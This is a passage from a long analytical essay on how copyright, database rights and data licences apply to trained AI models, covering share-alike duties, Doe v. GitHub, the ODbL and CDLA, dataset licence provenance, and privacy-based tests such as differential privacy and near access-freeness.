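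The anthology reading would avoid most of this. A book can contain one story under BY-SA and another under BY-NC-SA, each with its own notice, although the publisher could not sell the book without permission for the second story. Similarly, a developer would publish the weights with a list of the licensed works they are known to contain, and users would follow the licence of whichever work they extract.

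A developer can also avoid conflicts by choosing training data by licence. Using only works under attribution licences or in the public domain removes the share-alike problem but not the attribution problem. Training on BY-SA text alone and releasing the weights under BY-SA would satisfy either reading. Both choices exclude a great deal of useful data.

### Whether anyone owns copyright in the weights

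Weights can be placed under a share-alike licence only if there are rights in them to license. Copyright protects works that reflect a human author's free and creative choices, but a computer sets the weights, so copyright may not cover them.

The case for ownership relies on what people do before and during training. Lee and colleagues describe training as both a science and an art, in which people choose the network's design, assemble the data and monitor the run. But skill and expense are not enough for copyright. A developer who changes the size of the training batches wants a better model and can't predict how any particular weight will change, let alone choose its value for expressive reasons. The claim to copyright in the weights is therefore weak, although a claim to copyright in the selection of a carefully curated dataset may be stronger.

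If nobody owns copyright in the weights, a licence such as MIT or BY-SA gives users little they did not already have. The developer can keep the file secret or make people sign a contract before they receive it. But once the file is public, someone who never agreed to any terms could copy it, train it further and sell the result, as long as the file contained no protected text. A developer who released such weights under a share-alike licence to keep later versions open might have no right to enforce that condition.

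Authors would keep their rights in memorised works. The definition of Adapted Material requires it to be "subject to" copyright, which could mean that the adapter must have added something original. Szkalej and Senftleben reject that reading. They argue that the original author's copyright is enough, citing a Court of Justice of the European Union ruling that a parody need not be original in its own right. Every recipient of Adapted Material also receives a licence directly from the original author, so the chain of permissions does not depend on the developer owning any copyright.

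As a result, a developer may have no copyright in a weights file while thousands of other people have rights in parts of it. Bommarito's model comes close to this. Its MIT licence may have granted nothing, yet anyone copying the weights would still need a licence from the kernel's authors.

### *Doe v. GitHub*

The best-known lawsuit about open-source code and AI has so far produced no ruling on whether weights are bound by the code's licence. In 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing software, over Copilot and Codex, two coding tools trained on millions of projects from the platform. They complained that the tools reproduced their code without the credit its licences require.

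According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, the trial judge dismissed most of the claims in May 2023 but allowed a claim for breach of the open-source licences to continue. The appeal concerned a different claim, under a provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing or altering copyright management information. This is information attached to a work that identifies its author, owner or terms of use, such as the notice at the top of a code file.

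On 16 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of that claim in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026). The court accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury and could therefore sue, but held that the tools do not remove notices from existing copies. According to the programmers' own allegations, the tools create new works that never had those notices.

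The programmers also argued that the companies had broken the law when they used the code for training. The court refused to consider this argument because the programmers had raised it too late and, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, without giving the court sufficient notice. Another claimant could therefore still argue that a developer who strips licence notices from code before training breaks the same provision.

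People who usually agree about open software disagree about the ruling. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) welcomes it in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* as the defeat of an attempt to expand a narrow rule into a new source of liability. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, calls it the first major appellate ruling on how AI coding tools can use open-source code.

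Developers have some reason to worry, because the provision offered a way to enforce attribution without proving ordinary copyright infringement. But the ruling does not free the tools' outputs from open-source licences. If Copilot prints a long function from a GPL program, the programmer who wrote it can still argue that the output is an infringing copy. The appeals court did not decide whether such output infringes or whether the weights contain the function.

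### Extending share-alike to models by contract

Because existing licences reach only weights with protected traces, Szkalej and Senftleben propose a way for authors to bind other models as well. It has four steps:

1. The author reserves the right to text and data mining, so that commercial developers in the European Union can't rely on the general mining exception.
2. The author offers a new licence that permits training, on condition that the developer releases the finished model under share-alike terms.
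3. The developer gives the model only to people who accept those terms and promise to pass them on.
4. Anyone who runs the model as a service makes users accept the terms before it answers them, so that the outputs carry share-alike too.

Authors could require developers to share a model trained on their work without placing any conditions on its outputs. The duty would come from a promise the developer made in exchange for permission to train, so it would apply even if the model had kept nothing from the work. An encyclopaedia, for example, could require a company to share its model without having to extract an article from it.

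The main weakness is that a contract binds only those who agree to it. If a developer breaks the promise and posts clean weights online, the author can sue the developer, but a stranger who downloads the file has promised nothing and copies nothing protected. Ordinary copyleft works differently because everyone who copies a GPL program needs permission, whether or not they have agreed to anything.

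The proposal would also do little for works already released, because Creative Commons licences are irrevocable and authors could impose the new terms only on future work. BY-SA permits copying for any purpose, so a company could train on an existing Wikipedia article under the old licence even if the article's authors offered new terms. The company's private training copies would not trigger the attribution or share-alike requirements.

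Even for new work, developers may have other options. Research organisations can use a European exception that rightsholders cannot opt out of, and companies may train in Japan or rely on fair use in the United States. Szkalej and Senftleben acknowledge that developers may choose other data if they find share-alike terms unattractive. They add that a breach may be hard to prove when the licensed works were a small part of the training data.

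Some supporters of open licensing object on principle to a reservation against mining, because copyleft uses copyright to keep material free and the reservation would take away a freedom that the law already gives. Szkalej and Senftleben answer that the reservation would still help enlarge the stock of shared material, since the licence would allow training by anyone willing to share the result. That answer is persuasive when applied to a company that wants a closed model, but less so when applied to a small developer whose other data carry incompatible terms.

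Creative Commons considered revising its licences for AI and decided against it. Its licences deliberately impose no restrictions beyond copyright and similar rights, and people who reuse a work rely on that. Its members are also divided, with some regarding any control over uses outside copyright as a betrayal and others regarding it as essential. Its trademark policy bars authors who add restrictions to a Creative Commons licence from presenting the work as Creative Commons-licensed, so a licence of the kind Szkalej and Senftleben propose would need another name.

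Creative Commons is instead developing CC Signals, a separate set of tools with which authors can state how they want AI developers to use their work. The tools at first relied on developers to respect these preferences. Creative Commons changed its approach after people it consulted objected that preferences without enforcement would not shift power. Its *CC License Guidance* tells authors that the only way to be certain no AI uses their work is not to share it.

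## How database and data licences separate results from redistributed data

Copyright does not protect facts such as share prices or the locations of bus stops, so a licence for a table of them needs another legal basis. Several organisations have written licences with this in mind. These licences generally treat redistributing the data differently from publishing something computed from them, but they define the boundary differently.

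### The European right in collections of facts

Copyright can protect an original selection or arrangement of facts. This protection seldom helps the owner of a useful database. Users want the database to be complete and in an obvious order, such as alphabetical, which leaves little room for originality.

The European database right covers a database if its maker has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. The maker can then forbid others to extract or re-utilise the whole database or a substantial part of it. Extraction means moving that material into another medium in any way, and re-utilisation means offering it to the public.

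Only investment in collecting existing facts counts, not in creating them. A company that sends people out to record the opening hours of 50,000 shops may qualify, but a football league that draws up its own teams' fixture list does not, because it is creating the facts. The Court of Justice of the EU announced in *Press Release Nº 89/04* (2004) that neither fixture lists nor horse-racing schedules involve the necessary investment.

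Whether a part is substantial depends on its quality and its size relative to the whole database, according to Swan Turton's *Database protection narrowed*, a law firm's note on the racing case. Memorisation therefore matters less for facts than for texts. If a network trained on a database of 200,000 restaurants can reproduce 50 entries, the 0.025% it has kept is hardly substantial. If it has memorised 50 poems from an anthology of 200,000, each of those poems raises a copyright problem. Although nobody can own an address, a network that could return 150,000 of the restaurants' addresses might still infringe the database right.

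The law also forbids repeated and systematic extraction of insubstantial parts of a database if it conflicts with the database's normal exploitation or unreasonably harms its maker. In the racing case, the bookmaker William Hill repeatedly took small amounts of data, but 5RB, a barristers' chambers, notes that these did not add up to a substantial part of the database. A chatbot that gives out one address per question could eventually give out a substantial part.

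The Court of Justice of the European Union added a requirement in *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021). CV-Online ran a website of job advertisements. Melons ran a search engine that copied several such sites to its own server, let people search them all at once and linked to the original advertisements. The Court held that Melons was extracting and re-utilising CV-Online's database, but that CV-Online could forbid this only if it put at risk CV-Online's chance of recovering its investment. The Court wanted to balance that interest against the interest of users and competitors in building new products from the information.

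Database makers may find this risk hard to prove, according to *Access to information and competition concerns enter the sui generis rights infringement*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post on the ruling.

The ruling's reasoning carries over fairly naturally to AI, although the case did not concern it. A company might copy all of CV-Online's advertisements to train a model that estimates the salary for a given job title. The training copy transfers the whole database, so it is an extraction. But jobseekers would still need CV-Online to find vacancies, and CV-Online's investment would be at risk only if it also sold something like salary estimates. A chatbot that listed the vacancies would threaten that investment much more. The model's purpose therefore matters in Europe too, even before a developer relies on the exception for text and data mining.

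### Contracts over data that nobody owns

If neither copyright nor the database right protects data, their supplier can rely only on a contract. The leading European case is *Ryanair Ltd v PR Aviation BV* (2015). PR Aviation ran a website that compared the prices of low-cost flights and charged commission on bookings. It automatically collected Ryanair's prices from a dataset linked to the airline's website, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that prohibited commercial scraping.

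A Dutch appeal court found that Ryanair had not shown a substantial investment in its data, and the case proceeded on the basis that copyright did not protect the data either. PR Aviation argued that it was free to use them. The EU directive on databases gives lawful users certain rights that no contract can remove, such as the right to extract insubstantial parts. The Court of Justice held that these rights apply only to databases that the directive protects, so the supplier of any other database may restrict its use by contract, subject to national law.

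Oddly, the owner of an unprotected database can impose restrictions that the owner of a protected one cannot. PR Aviation objected that this would make legal protection less attractive. The Court replied that protection is still valuable because it arises automatically, without any agreement. An airline with a database right could act against any scraper, whereas Ryanair had to show that PR Aviation had accepted its terms.

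A contract could therefore forbid a company from publishing a model trained on flight prices, even if nobody could recover any of the prices from the weights. But, as with a contractual share-alike clause, a third party who later downloads the model has not agreed to the contract.

The United States has no database right, and its Supreme Court held in 1991 that the effort of compiling a telephone directory does not entitle it to copyright. Suppliers of facts there depend heavily on contracts, and courts disagree about how far federal law allows this. The Copyright Act overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Contract law is state law, so a promise not to copy something may be unenforceable if it creates such a right.

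Two appeals courts have differed on whether federal copyright law displaces a contract that restricts copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a cheap consumer edition of a telephone database and put the listings online, in breach of the licence in the box. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who make it. In 2022 the Second Circuit considered a claim by Genius, a website whose terms forbade visitors to copy its transcriptions of song lyrics commercially, that Google had broken those terms. The court held that federal law displaced the claim because a promise not to copy was too similar to copyright.

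Under the reasoning in the Genius case, clauses that simply forbid copying are the most likely to be unenforceable. A promise to pay for data, or to publish any model trained on them, has a better chance of being enforced because it goes beyond the rights that copyright provides. Still, a supplier protected only by a contract cannot be sure that an American court will enforce it.

### The Open Database License and a road detector

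OpenStreetMap is a map of the world that volunteers build and anyone can download. Its data are licensed under the Open Database License (ODbL), a share-alike licence for databases. Open Data Commons' *ODC Open Database License v1.0* combines a copyright licence, a licence of the database right and a contract, so that it has some legal basis in most countries. In the United States, the licence may have to rely mainly on the contract.

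The licence distinguishes two things that someone might make from a database:

- A **Derivative Database** is a new database based on the original, including one that contains a substantial part of its contents. Anyone who uses it publicly must license it under the ODbL or a compatible licence.
- A **Produced Work** is "a work (such as an image, audiovisual material, text, or sounds)" that results from using all or a substantial part of the contents. Its maker may choose the terms but must include a notice of where the data came from and how they are licensed.

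Open Data Commons explains the difference with a map. Adding the locations of post offices to a geographic database creates a derivative database. A picture of the map generated from the database is not a derivative database, because it is no longer a collection of records.

Suppose a team wants a network to find roads in satellite pictures. The team downloads all the roads in one country from OpenStreetMap, corrects some and adds missing ones. It trains the network on pairs of satellite pictures and road lines, then runs it on pictures of another country.

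The corrected road lines are a Derivative Database, since they contain a substantial part of the original in altered form. The network's weights ordinarily are not, because the ODbL defines a database as a collection of material that is systematically arranged and "individually accessible", and nobody can look up a particular road in the weights. The weights could be a Produced Work, because although the examples in that definition include nothing like a file of weights, the words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive.

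The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *OpenStreetMap Attribution Guideline* (2021) discusses almost the same case, but with buildings instead of roads. The table applies its guidance to the road detector.

| Item | Duty if the team makes it public |
|---|---|
| Road lines used for training | Offer them under the ODbL |
| The trained network | Credit OpenStreetMap in the documentation |
| Roads that the network finds in new pictures | None |
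| A substantial part of OpenStreetMap, recreated with the network | Treat it as a Derivative Database, under the ODbL |

The last row exists because, as the foundation explains, sophisticated models can be "overtrained" until they can recreate the training set. The guideline is not entirely clear on whether the ODbL would then cover the weights or only the roads recreated from them. The second reading fits the licence better, because a list of recreated roads is a database and the weights are not. But a team that publishes a model to pass on the map would have difficulty using that distinction as a defence.

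Roads that the detector draws in the training country are not evidence of memorisation alone, because the satellite pictures show the same roads. A road that trees hide completely would be more suspicious if the detector drew it exactly where OpenStreetMap has it.

If someone publicly uses a Produced Work made from a Derivative Database, the ODbL treats the Derivative Database as publicly used too. If the network counted as a Produced Work, the team could publish it only if it also offered recipients the whole set of corrected road lines, a file of its changes, or the method of making them. The team could keep the network under its own terms. Share-alike would therefore apply to the training data but not the weights, which is roughly the opposite of what many people expect.

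The share-alike duty does not apply to internal use, so a team can keep both the network and its training data private. The duty also does not apply to insubstantial extracts. The foundation requires no credit for a still map image with fewer than 100 features, which suggests that a test set of a few dozen roads would count as insubstantial.

The guideline deserves considerable weight because the foundation licenses OpenStreetMap's data and describes the guideline as a safe harbour. But the foundation also states that the licence prevails where the two differ, and other publishers who use the ODbL have not agreed to the guideline. The guideline's credit requirement is weakest where a network has learned only what roads look like. Such a network contains no substantial part of the map, so the database right gives the foundation little control over it, and the duty to give credit probably rests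 on the contract.

### Agreements that free the results of computation

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software projects, dealt with the results of analysis more directly, by naming them and exempting them from the licence. Its first data agreements came in a permissive version and a share-alike version called Sharing.

The permissive version of the Linux Foundation's *Community Data License Agreement* (2017) requires anyone who publishes the data to keep the credits and pass on the text of the agreement. It places no obligations on "Results", meaning whatever a user obtains by analysing the data with a computer. The share-alike version, reproduced in SPDX's licence catalogue as *Community Data License Agreement Sharing 1.0*, treats Results the same way. A company could train a model on data under the Sharing agreement and sell the model as a closed product,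 but if it published an improved version of the data, it would have to do so under the same agreement.

Both agreements add that Results "shall not include more than a de minimis portion of the Data", meaning a trivially small one. According to the Linux Foundation's *Permissive Version 2.0 FAQ*, the drafters wanted to allow small snippets of the data but exclude Results that contain so much of it that they effectively replace it. They set no percentage because what is trivial depends on how much data the user received. The user must also have kept a particular item for its value to that analysis, not because it is useful to everyone.

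This limit can be hard to apply, as with the support vector machine that kept an average of 121 of its 2,000 training pictures. It passes the test of purpose because it keeps pictures to mark the boundary between two kinds of clothing. But 121 pictures are 6% of the collection, complete and unaltered, which may be too many to count as trivial. A nearest-neighbour model clearly fails because it keeps all its training data. An owner who published the model would also be publishing the data, and the Sharing agreement would require share-alike terms. The owner of a large language model would have to estimate how much of the dataset the weights can reproduce.

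Version 2.0 of the Linux Foundation's permissive *Community Data License Agreement* removed this difficulty. It defines Results as any outcome of computational analysis, "including for example machine learning models and models' insights", and sets no limit on how much data they may contain. The drafters considered models that return parts of their training data in response to some inputs, and decided that this should not count as sharing the data.

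Read literally, version 2.0 would exempt even the nearest-neighbour model from its terms. This matters little, because anyone sharing the data itself only has to include the agreement's text. The drafters deliberately dropped the duty to give credit. A similar definition in a share-alike licence would be much riskier, because anyone could avoid the share-alike duty by storing the data in a model.

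A developer who received data under the first permissive agreement can also use them under a later version, and so avoid the old limit. The Sharing agreement keeps the limit, and version 2.0 is not meant to replace that agreement.

As with the MIT licence on Bommarito's model of the Linux kernel, neither version can release rights that belong to somebody else.

### Separate permissions for a trained model

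The Montreal Data License, by contrast, lets the supplier control what happens to the model. In *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses*, Benjamin, Gagnon and colleagues (2019) complain that existing licences don't distinguish between kinds of "use". They note that it is unclear whether weights are a derivative work under a share-alike licence, or whether a ban on commercial use rules out a company's basic research. They instead offer a list of permissions that a supplier can grant or withhold individually.

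Their example is a database of past share trades. The table shows what a firm could do with a network that predicts prices under each permission.

| Permission | What the firm may do with the network |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Train it to measure its performance, but not reuse the trained weights |
| Research | Keep and improve it, but not trade on its predictions |
| Publish | Also release it to others, who may use it only for research and publication |
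| Internal use | Trade with the firm's own money |
| Output commercialisation | Also sell predictions or trade for clients, but not hand over the network |
| Model commercialisation | Also sell the network itself |

These permissions apply regardless of what the network has retained from the data. The licence defines a trained model as one whose weights "embody insights from the Data", and neither copyright nor the database right protects insights. A firm with only the research permission may not trade on its network's predictions, even if it can prove that nobody could recover any of the recorded trades from the weights.

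Benjamin and colleagues address recoverability in their definition of a "representation", a substitute for the data that contains no individual data points and does not let anyone infer them with existing technology. The licence text at the end of the paper omits this requirement and defines a representation simply as a transformation of data into a different form. A coded copy of every record would meet that definition, so a supplier who copied the licence text could not rely on it to keep individual records safe.

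Benjamin and colleagues describe the licence's rights over models as enforceable contracts and advise against recognising property in data as such. The licence is therefore weak, as contracts usually are, against people who never agreed to it. The Linux Foundation's version 2.0 avoids this problem because it contains no terms that would need enforcing against them.

### Derived data and share prices

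Commercial suppliers, including stock exchanges such as Nasdaq, often treat "derived data" more leniently than the data they sell. A typical clause in an exchange's contract requires that nobody can work back from the derived data to the original prices, and that the derived data do not serve as a substitute for them. Even when data meet both conditions, the exchange may still charge a fee or ask for a report.

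An average price looks like an easy case. If a newspaper publishes the average closing price of a share over the past 20 trading days, readers cannot work out any of the 20 prices from it. But a newspaper that publishes the average every day gives away more. Each day the newest price enters the average and the oldest one drops out, so

today's price = price 20 trading days ago + 20 × (today's average − yesterday's average)

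If the 20-day average closing price rises from £50.00 to £50.10 in a day and the price 20 trading days ago was £48, today's price is £48 + 20 × £0.10 = £50. Any reader could do this calculation, because old closing prices are usually easy to find. Rounding the averages to the nearest penny would help only a little, because a reader could still tell that today's price is between £49.80 and £50.20. A daily series of averages may therefore fail the test of recovery even though a single average passes it.

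Under the substitution test, a result can also count as redistributed data if customers could use it in place of the original. An average over the last five seconds of trading may hide the individual trades, but many customers would still use it instead of the exchange's live price. They could not use a yearly average that way.

A network that predicts prices can pass or fail the same two tests. Suppose a firm trains one on ten years of share prices to estimate the probability that a share will rise tomorrow. If the network has not memorised the price history, it should pass both tests, because nobody can recover the prices from it and nobody who needs today's price would accept a forecast instead.

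A second network might estimate the current price of every share from news reports and prices on other exchanges, and publish its estimates each second. If the estimates are accurate enough, customers could cancel their subscriptions to the exchange's data, and the network's output would fail the substitution test. The exchange could then object to the network even if, like the first, it has kept none of the prices it was trained on. Copyright gives no similar right over facts, although the Court of Justice's concern for CV-Online's investment comes close.

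The substitution test also has no clear limit, because almost any good forecast replaces some analysis that people would otherwise have bought data to do. A firm that plans to train on licensed prices would be wise to ask for a definition of "substitute" before signing.

### Missing and mistaken dataset licences

Developers often do not know which licence applies, although all of the above assumes that they do. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections. These datasets are used for fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a language model to follow instructions. The researchers looked for a licence from each dataset's creators and compared it with the one listed on three websites where developers find datasets.

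| Website | No licence listed | Licence category listed as too permissive |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

The researchers checked papers and project pages by hand, which reduced the share of datasets with no known licence to about 31%. Around 46% allowed commercial use, and 23% allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Labelling errors often arose because someone had mistaken the accompanying software's licence for the data's. A developer who trusted the label might sell a model trained on data that the creators had released only for research.

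Non-commercial and academic-only terms were also becoming more common, applying to 61% of the datasets from 2023, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years. Part of the rise came from datasets generated by language models. Mahari and colleagues counted OpenAI's terms of use as non-commercial because the terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. They acknowledge that these terms are a contract, which may not bind people who did not generate the text themselves.

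The researchers argue that developers can often treat a dataset with no licence as open to commercial use, because its creators have imposed no conditions, though this depends on the country and on how much risk they will accept. That is reasonable in the United States for a table of temperatures, but much less safe for a collection of short stories, because copyright applies even without a notice and a missing licence does not give permission.

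Mahari and colleagues chose popular fine-tuning collections, so their percentages do not describe the far larger web collections that developers first train language models on. They also recorded the licences that dataset creators had chosen without establishing whether those creators had the right to grant them, and many creators had compiled text that other people wrote.

The initiative's 2024 follow-up covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets and their sources. Fewer than a third of the datasets carried restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the content in widely used ones came from sources with non-commercial restrictions. A developer could therefore comply with a dataset's licence and still need permission from the people whose work is in it.

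## Tests for deciding when data have been transformed enough

Court rulings, data contracts and open data licences all distinguish data from what people compute from the data, but someone still has to decide which category a particular model belongs to. Some proposed tests examine the training method, while others examine the model's outputs or what an outsider could recover from its weights, so a model can pass one test and fail another.

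### Differential privacy

A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any result. Computer scientists developed the idea to protect people whose details are in a database. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, gives the standard definition. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and any set of results *S*,

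P(result from *D* is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(result from *D′* is in *S*) + δ

A smaller ε gives a stricter guarantee. With ε = 1, one record can multiply a probability by at most about 2.72, and with ε = 2 by at most about 7.39. The number δ allows for a small probability of failure.

Suppose a user would have a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a certain poem from a model that was not trained on it. If the developer adds the poem to the training data and uses ε = 2, the chance rises to at most 7.4 in a billion, plus δ. However someone uses the finished model, even by sending a million prompts or studying the weights directly, their chance of getting the poem is at most 7.4 times what it would have been if the developer had left it out, plus δ.

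Ordinary averages fail this test. In the class of 25 pupils, the average was 60 with one pupil's mark and 59 without it. A result of 60 is therefore certain with that record and impossible without it, which no value of ε allows. To pass, the teacher would have to add random noise. With marks from 0 to 100 and ε = 1, a standard method would typically shift the average by about four marks for 25 pupils, but by only 0.004 for 25,000. A licence that exempted only differentially private results would still apply to nearly every published average.

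For a neural network, the computer caps each training example's effect on an adjustment to the weights and adds noise to the adjustment.

### VaultGemma

Google has trained a language model with one billion weights using differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest open-weight model trained this way. Its privacy guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

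The researchers ran the usual extraction test, with 50-token prompts and continuations, on about a million samples from the training data. They also counted near-copies that differed by up to 10%. They found no memorised text in the model, but all the ordinary Gemma models they compared it with had memorised some.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi write in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably missed the sequences VaultGemma was most likely to memorise. Their worry is reasonable because the training collection holds 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, and a million samples cover roughly one in 13,000 of them.

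The protection reduces performance considerably. The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in per cent, with those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and a slightly larger version of GPT-2.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

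Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The gap is largest in general knowledge, which fits Feldman's argument about rare cases, since the answer to a trivia question may appear in only a few records. However, Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so private training may not explain the whole gap.

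VaultGemma also makes more factual mistakes than Gemma 3 when it writes. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the proportion of factual statements in each model's texts that were correct. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2.

### Works that appear in many records

Differential privacy protects individual records, but a work may appear in many of them. If a poem is in seven records, removing it changes all seven, and the factor e^ε applies seven times. With ε = 2, the combined factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The poem's one-in-a-billion chance of being generated could then rise to about one in 800.

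This could happen with VaultGemma. Google's training mixture included some documents up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues note that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. Copies of the same text on other websites would weaken the guarantee further. The figure of one in 800 is only an upper bound, but it shows that the guarantee is weakest for popular works, which models are most likely to memorise.

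Length causes a similar problem. A novel of 130,000 tokens fills about 127 of VaultGemma's sequences. A passage that appears in only one sequence has the full protection. But for anything that runs through the whole book, such as a distinctive character, the factor is e²⁵⁴, which is too large to be a meaningful limit.

Cohen proves that differential privacy protects careful users from copying if the dataset is "golden", meaning that no copyrighted work's expression appears in more than one item. A golden dataset could include the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. It could include any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, because the painting is out of copyright. Licensing every item does not make a dataset golden, because two licensed adaptations may share expression from the same original.

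Let β be the highest chance that the user would copy a given work by accident with a model that had no access to it, and let *N* be the number of copyrighted works on which the dataset draws. The chance that the user copies any work is then at most

(e^ε × *N* + 1) × β + *N* × δ

With 10,000 works, VaultGemma's ε and δ, and β at one in a billion, this comes to about one in 13,000. Cohen thinks experts could check tens of thousands of items for shared expression, at considerable expense, but calls the task hopeless for a collection large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch. The result is therefore more useful to a company fine-tuning a model on a small licensed archive than to the company that built the model.

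### Near access-freeness

Differential privacy restricts everything a model learns from a record, although copyright restricts only the copying of expression. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a test aimed more closely at copyright. They compare a model *p* with a "safe" model that never had access to a certain work *C*. The model is *k*-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work *C*, every prompt *x* and every output *y*,

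*p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(*y* | *x*)

If the safe model has a 10⁻²¹ chance of producing a passage from a novel and *k* is 10, the tested model's chance can be at most 1,024 times as high, or about 10⁻¹⁸. The test allows the model to learn from the novel as long as it does not become much more likely than the safe model to produce any particular text.

Vyas and colleagues also give a method for building such a model. The developer splits the data into two halves, with each work in only one half, and trains a model on each. To answer a prompt, the combined model takes the lower of the two models' probabilities for each possible output, then scales these values up so that they sum to one.

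Suppose a user asks for a poem. The first model recites memorised poem A half the time and otherwise writes something new. The second does the same with poem B. Neither has seen the other's poem, so the lower of the two models' probabilities is practically zero for both A and B. Only the new poems remain, with their probabilities doubled, so *k* equals 1. The developer has removed both memorised poems without adding noise to the training.

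The same method can fail badly. Cohen considers a prompt that describes the ideas in Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* without using its wording. In the example, the first model always answers with the whole book, while the second was not trained on it and gives every possible text, including the book, some minute probability. The lower of the two probabilities is zero for every text except the book, so after scaling, the combined model outputs the book with certainty. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, because the theorem's *k* depends on the prompt and is enormous for this one.

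A model can leak its training data even if *k* is small for every prompt, because the guarantee covers one answer at a time. Cohen describes a model that answers each numbered question with "0" or "1" almost at random, with a slight bias towards the corresponding bit of the training data. If *k* is 0.1, the model can give the correct bit 53.6% of the time. A user who asks the same question 1,000 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time. By repeating each question enough times, the user can recover the entire dataset. Nobody would build such a model by accident, but it passes the test. Differential privacy does not have this weakness, because its limit covers all of a user's prompts together.

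Cohen reports an experiment in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image model protected by a version of the method. They raised their chance of obtaining an infringing copy from 0.4% to 13.6% by repeatedly entering a picture's original caption. The version they attacked differed from the published algorithm, so the result is only suggestive of how well the original works.

### Why copyright is not a limit on probabilities

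To decide whether one song copies another, a court compares the two songs. If the choruses match because the second songwriter copied the first, it is no defence that this was unlikely to happen. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann make a related objection to near access-freeness, and Cohen accepts it. They argue that someone who copied a work from the claimant is still liable even if they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. A low probability of copying still matters in practice because it means fewer copies, but it does not make a copy lawful.

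*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that both tests are too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. Copyright lets people take facts and ideas from a single source. For example, an American court allowed the broadcaster CBS to use a writer's theory about the fate of the gangster John Dillinger. Differential privacy would limit how much a model could learn from that writer's book, even if the model copied none of the wording. Near access-freeness can also block a lawful parody, because a model trained without the original song would hardly ever produce one.

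The tests are too lenient when a work's expression reaches the model through other works. A model trained on Andy Warhol's 16 portraits of Prince, which he based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, could reproduce protected features of the photograph even if it was not in the training data. There would be no photograph to remove from the dataset, so a test that compares results with and without it would detect no copying.

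Cohen agrees that no formula can replace copyright law and aims only for conditions strict enough to prevent copying. On that view, passing a strict test is good evidence that a developer has not copied, but failing it does little to show that the developer has.

### When a model is anonymous

European data protection law has a comparable boundary, because it covers personal data but not anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, applied this boundary to AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even though they look nothing like the original records.

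Some models can never qualify, such as one that a developer has fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. For other models, two likelihoods must both be insignificant for every person in the training data:

1. that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by calculating probabilities
2. that someone could obtain the data through prompts, deliberately or by accident

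The authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. These depend on cost, time, available technology, what else the person knows and who has access to the model. A model that only a hospital's staff can use may need less testing than one that anybody can download and attack by unknown methods.

The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", so the test is less precise than a formula. But it addresses whether people can get the data back, which is what a licensor would want to know.

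### What carries over to licensed data

Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, sees a close parallel between personal data and copyrighted works in a model, since the weights may encode either kind of content so that it cannot be neatly removed. Hacker would treat a memorised work as reproduced in the weights if the model can produce it with "reasonable efforts by a typical user". This test resembles Lemley and Cooper's standard of straightforward extraction, but is narrower than the anonymity test, which also takes account of experts and people with unauthorised access to the model.

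The requirement to consider each person also works well for licensed data. A developer cannot call a model anonymous just because it reveals only 20 people out of 10,000, and the same reasoning applies when a model has memorised only a few articles from a large collection.

The EDPB also says that if a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully but can show that running the finished model involves no personal data, the earlier breach should not make the model's later use unlawful. Under current copyright rulings, weights that retain no protected material are in a similar position, although Getty's appeal could change that in the United Kingdom.

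Privacy law and copyright protect different content. A date of birth is personal data however a model expresses it, but nobody has copyright in it. A wrong date attached to a real person can also be personal data, whereas a poem garbled beyond recognition is no longer a copy. A privacy regulator may object if someone can merely infer that a patient's record was in the training data, while a copyright licence does not normally prohibit revealing that a developer used a particular article. The database right falls between the two because it covers facts, but only when someone takes a substantial part of the database.

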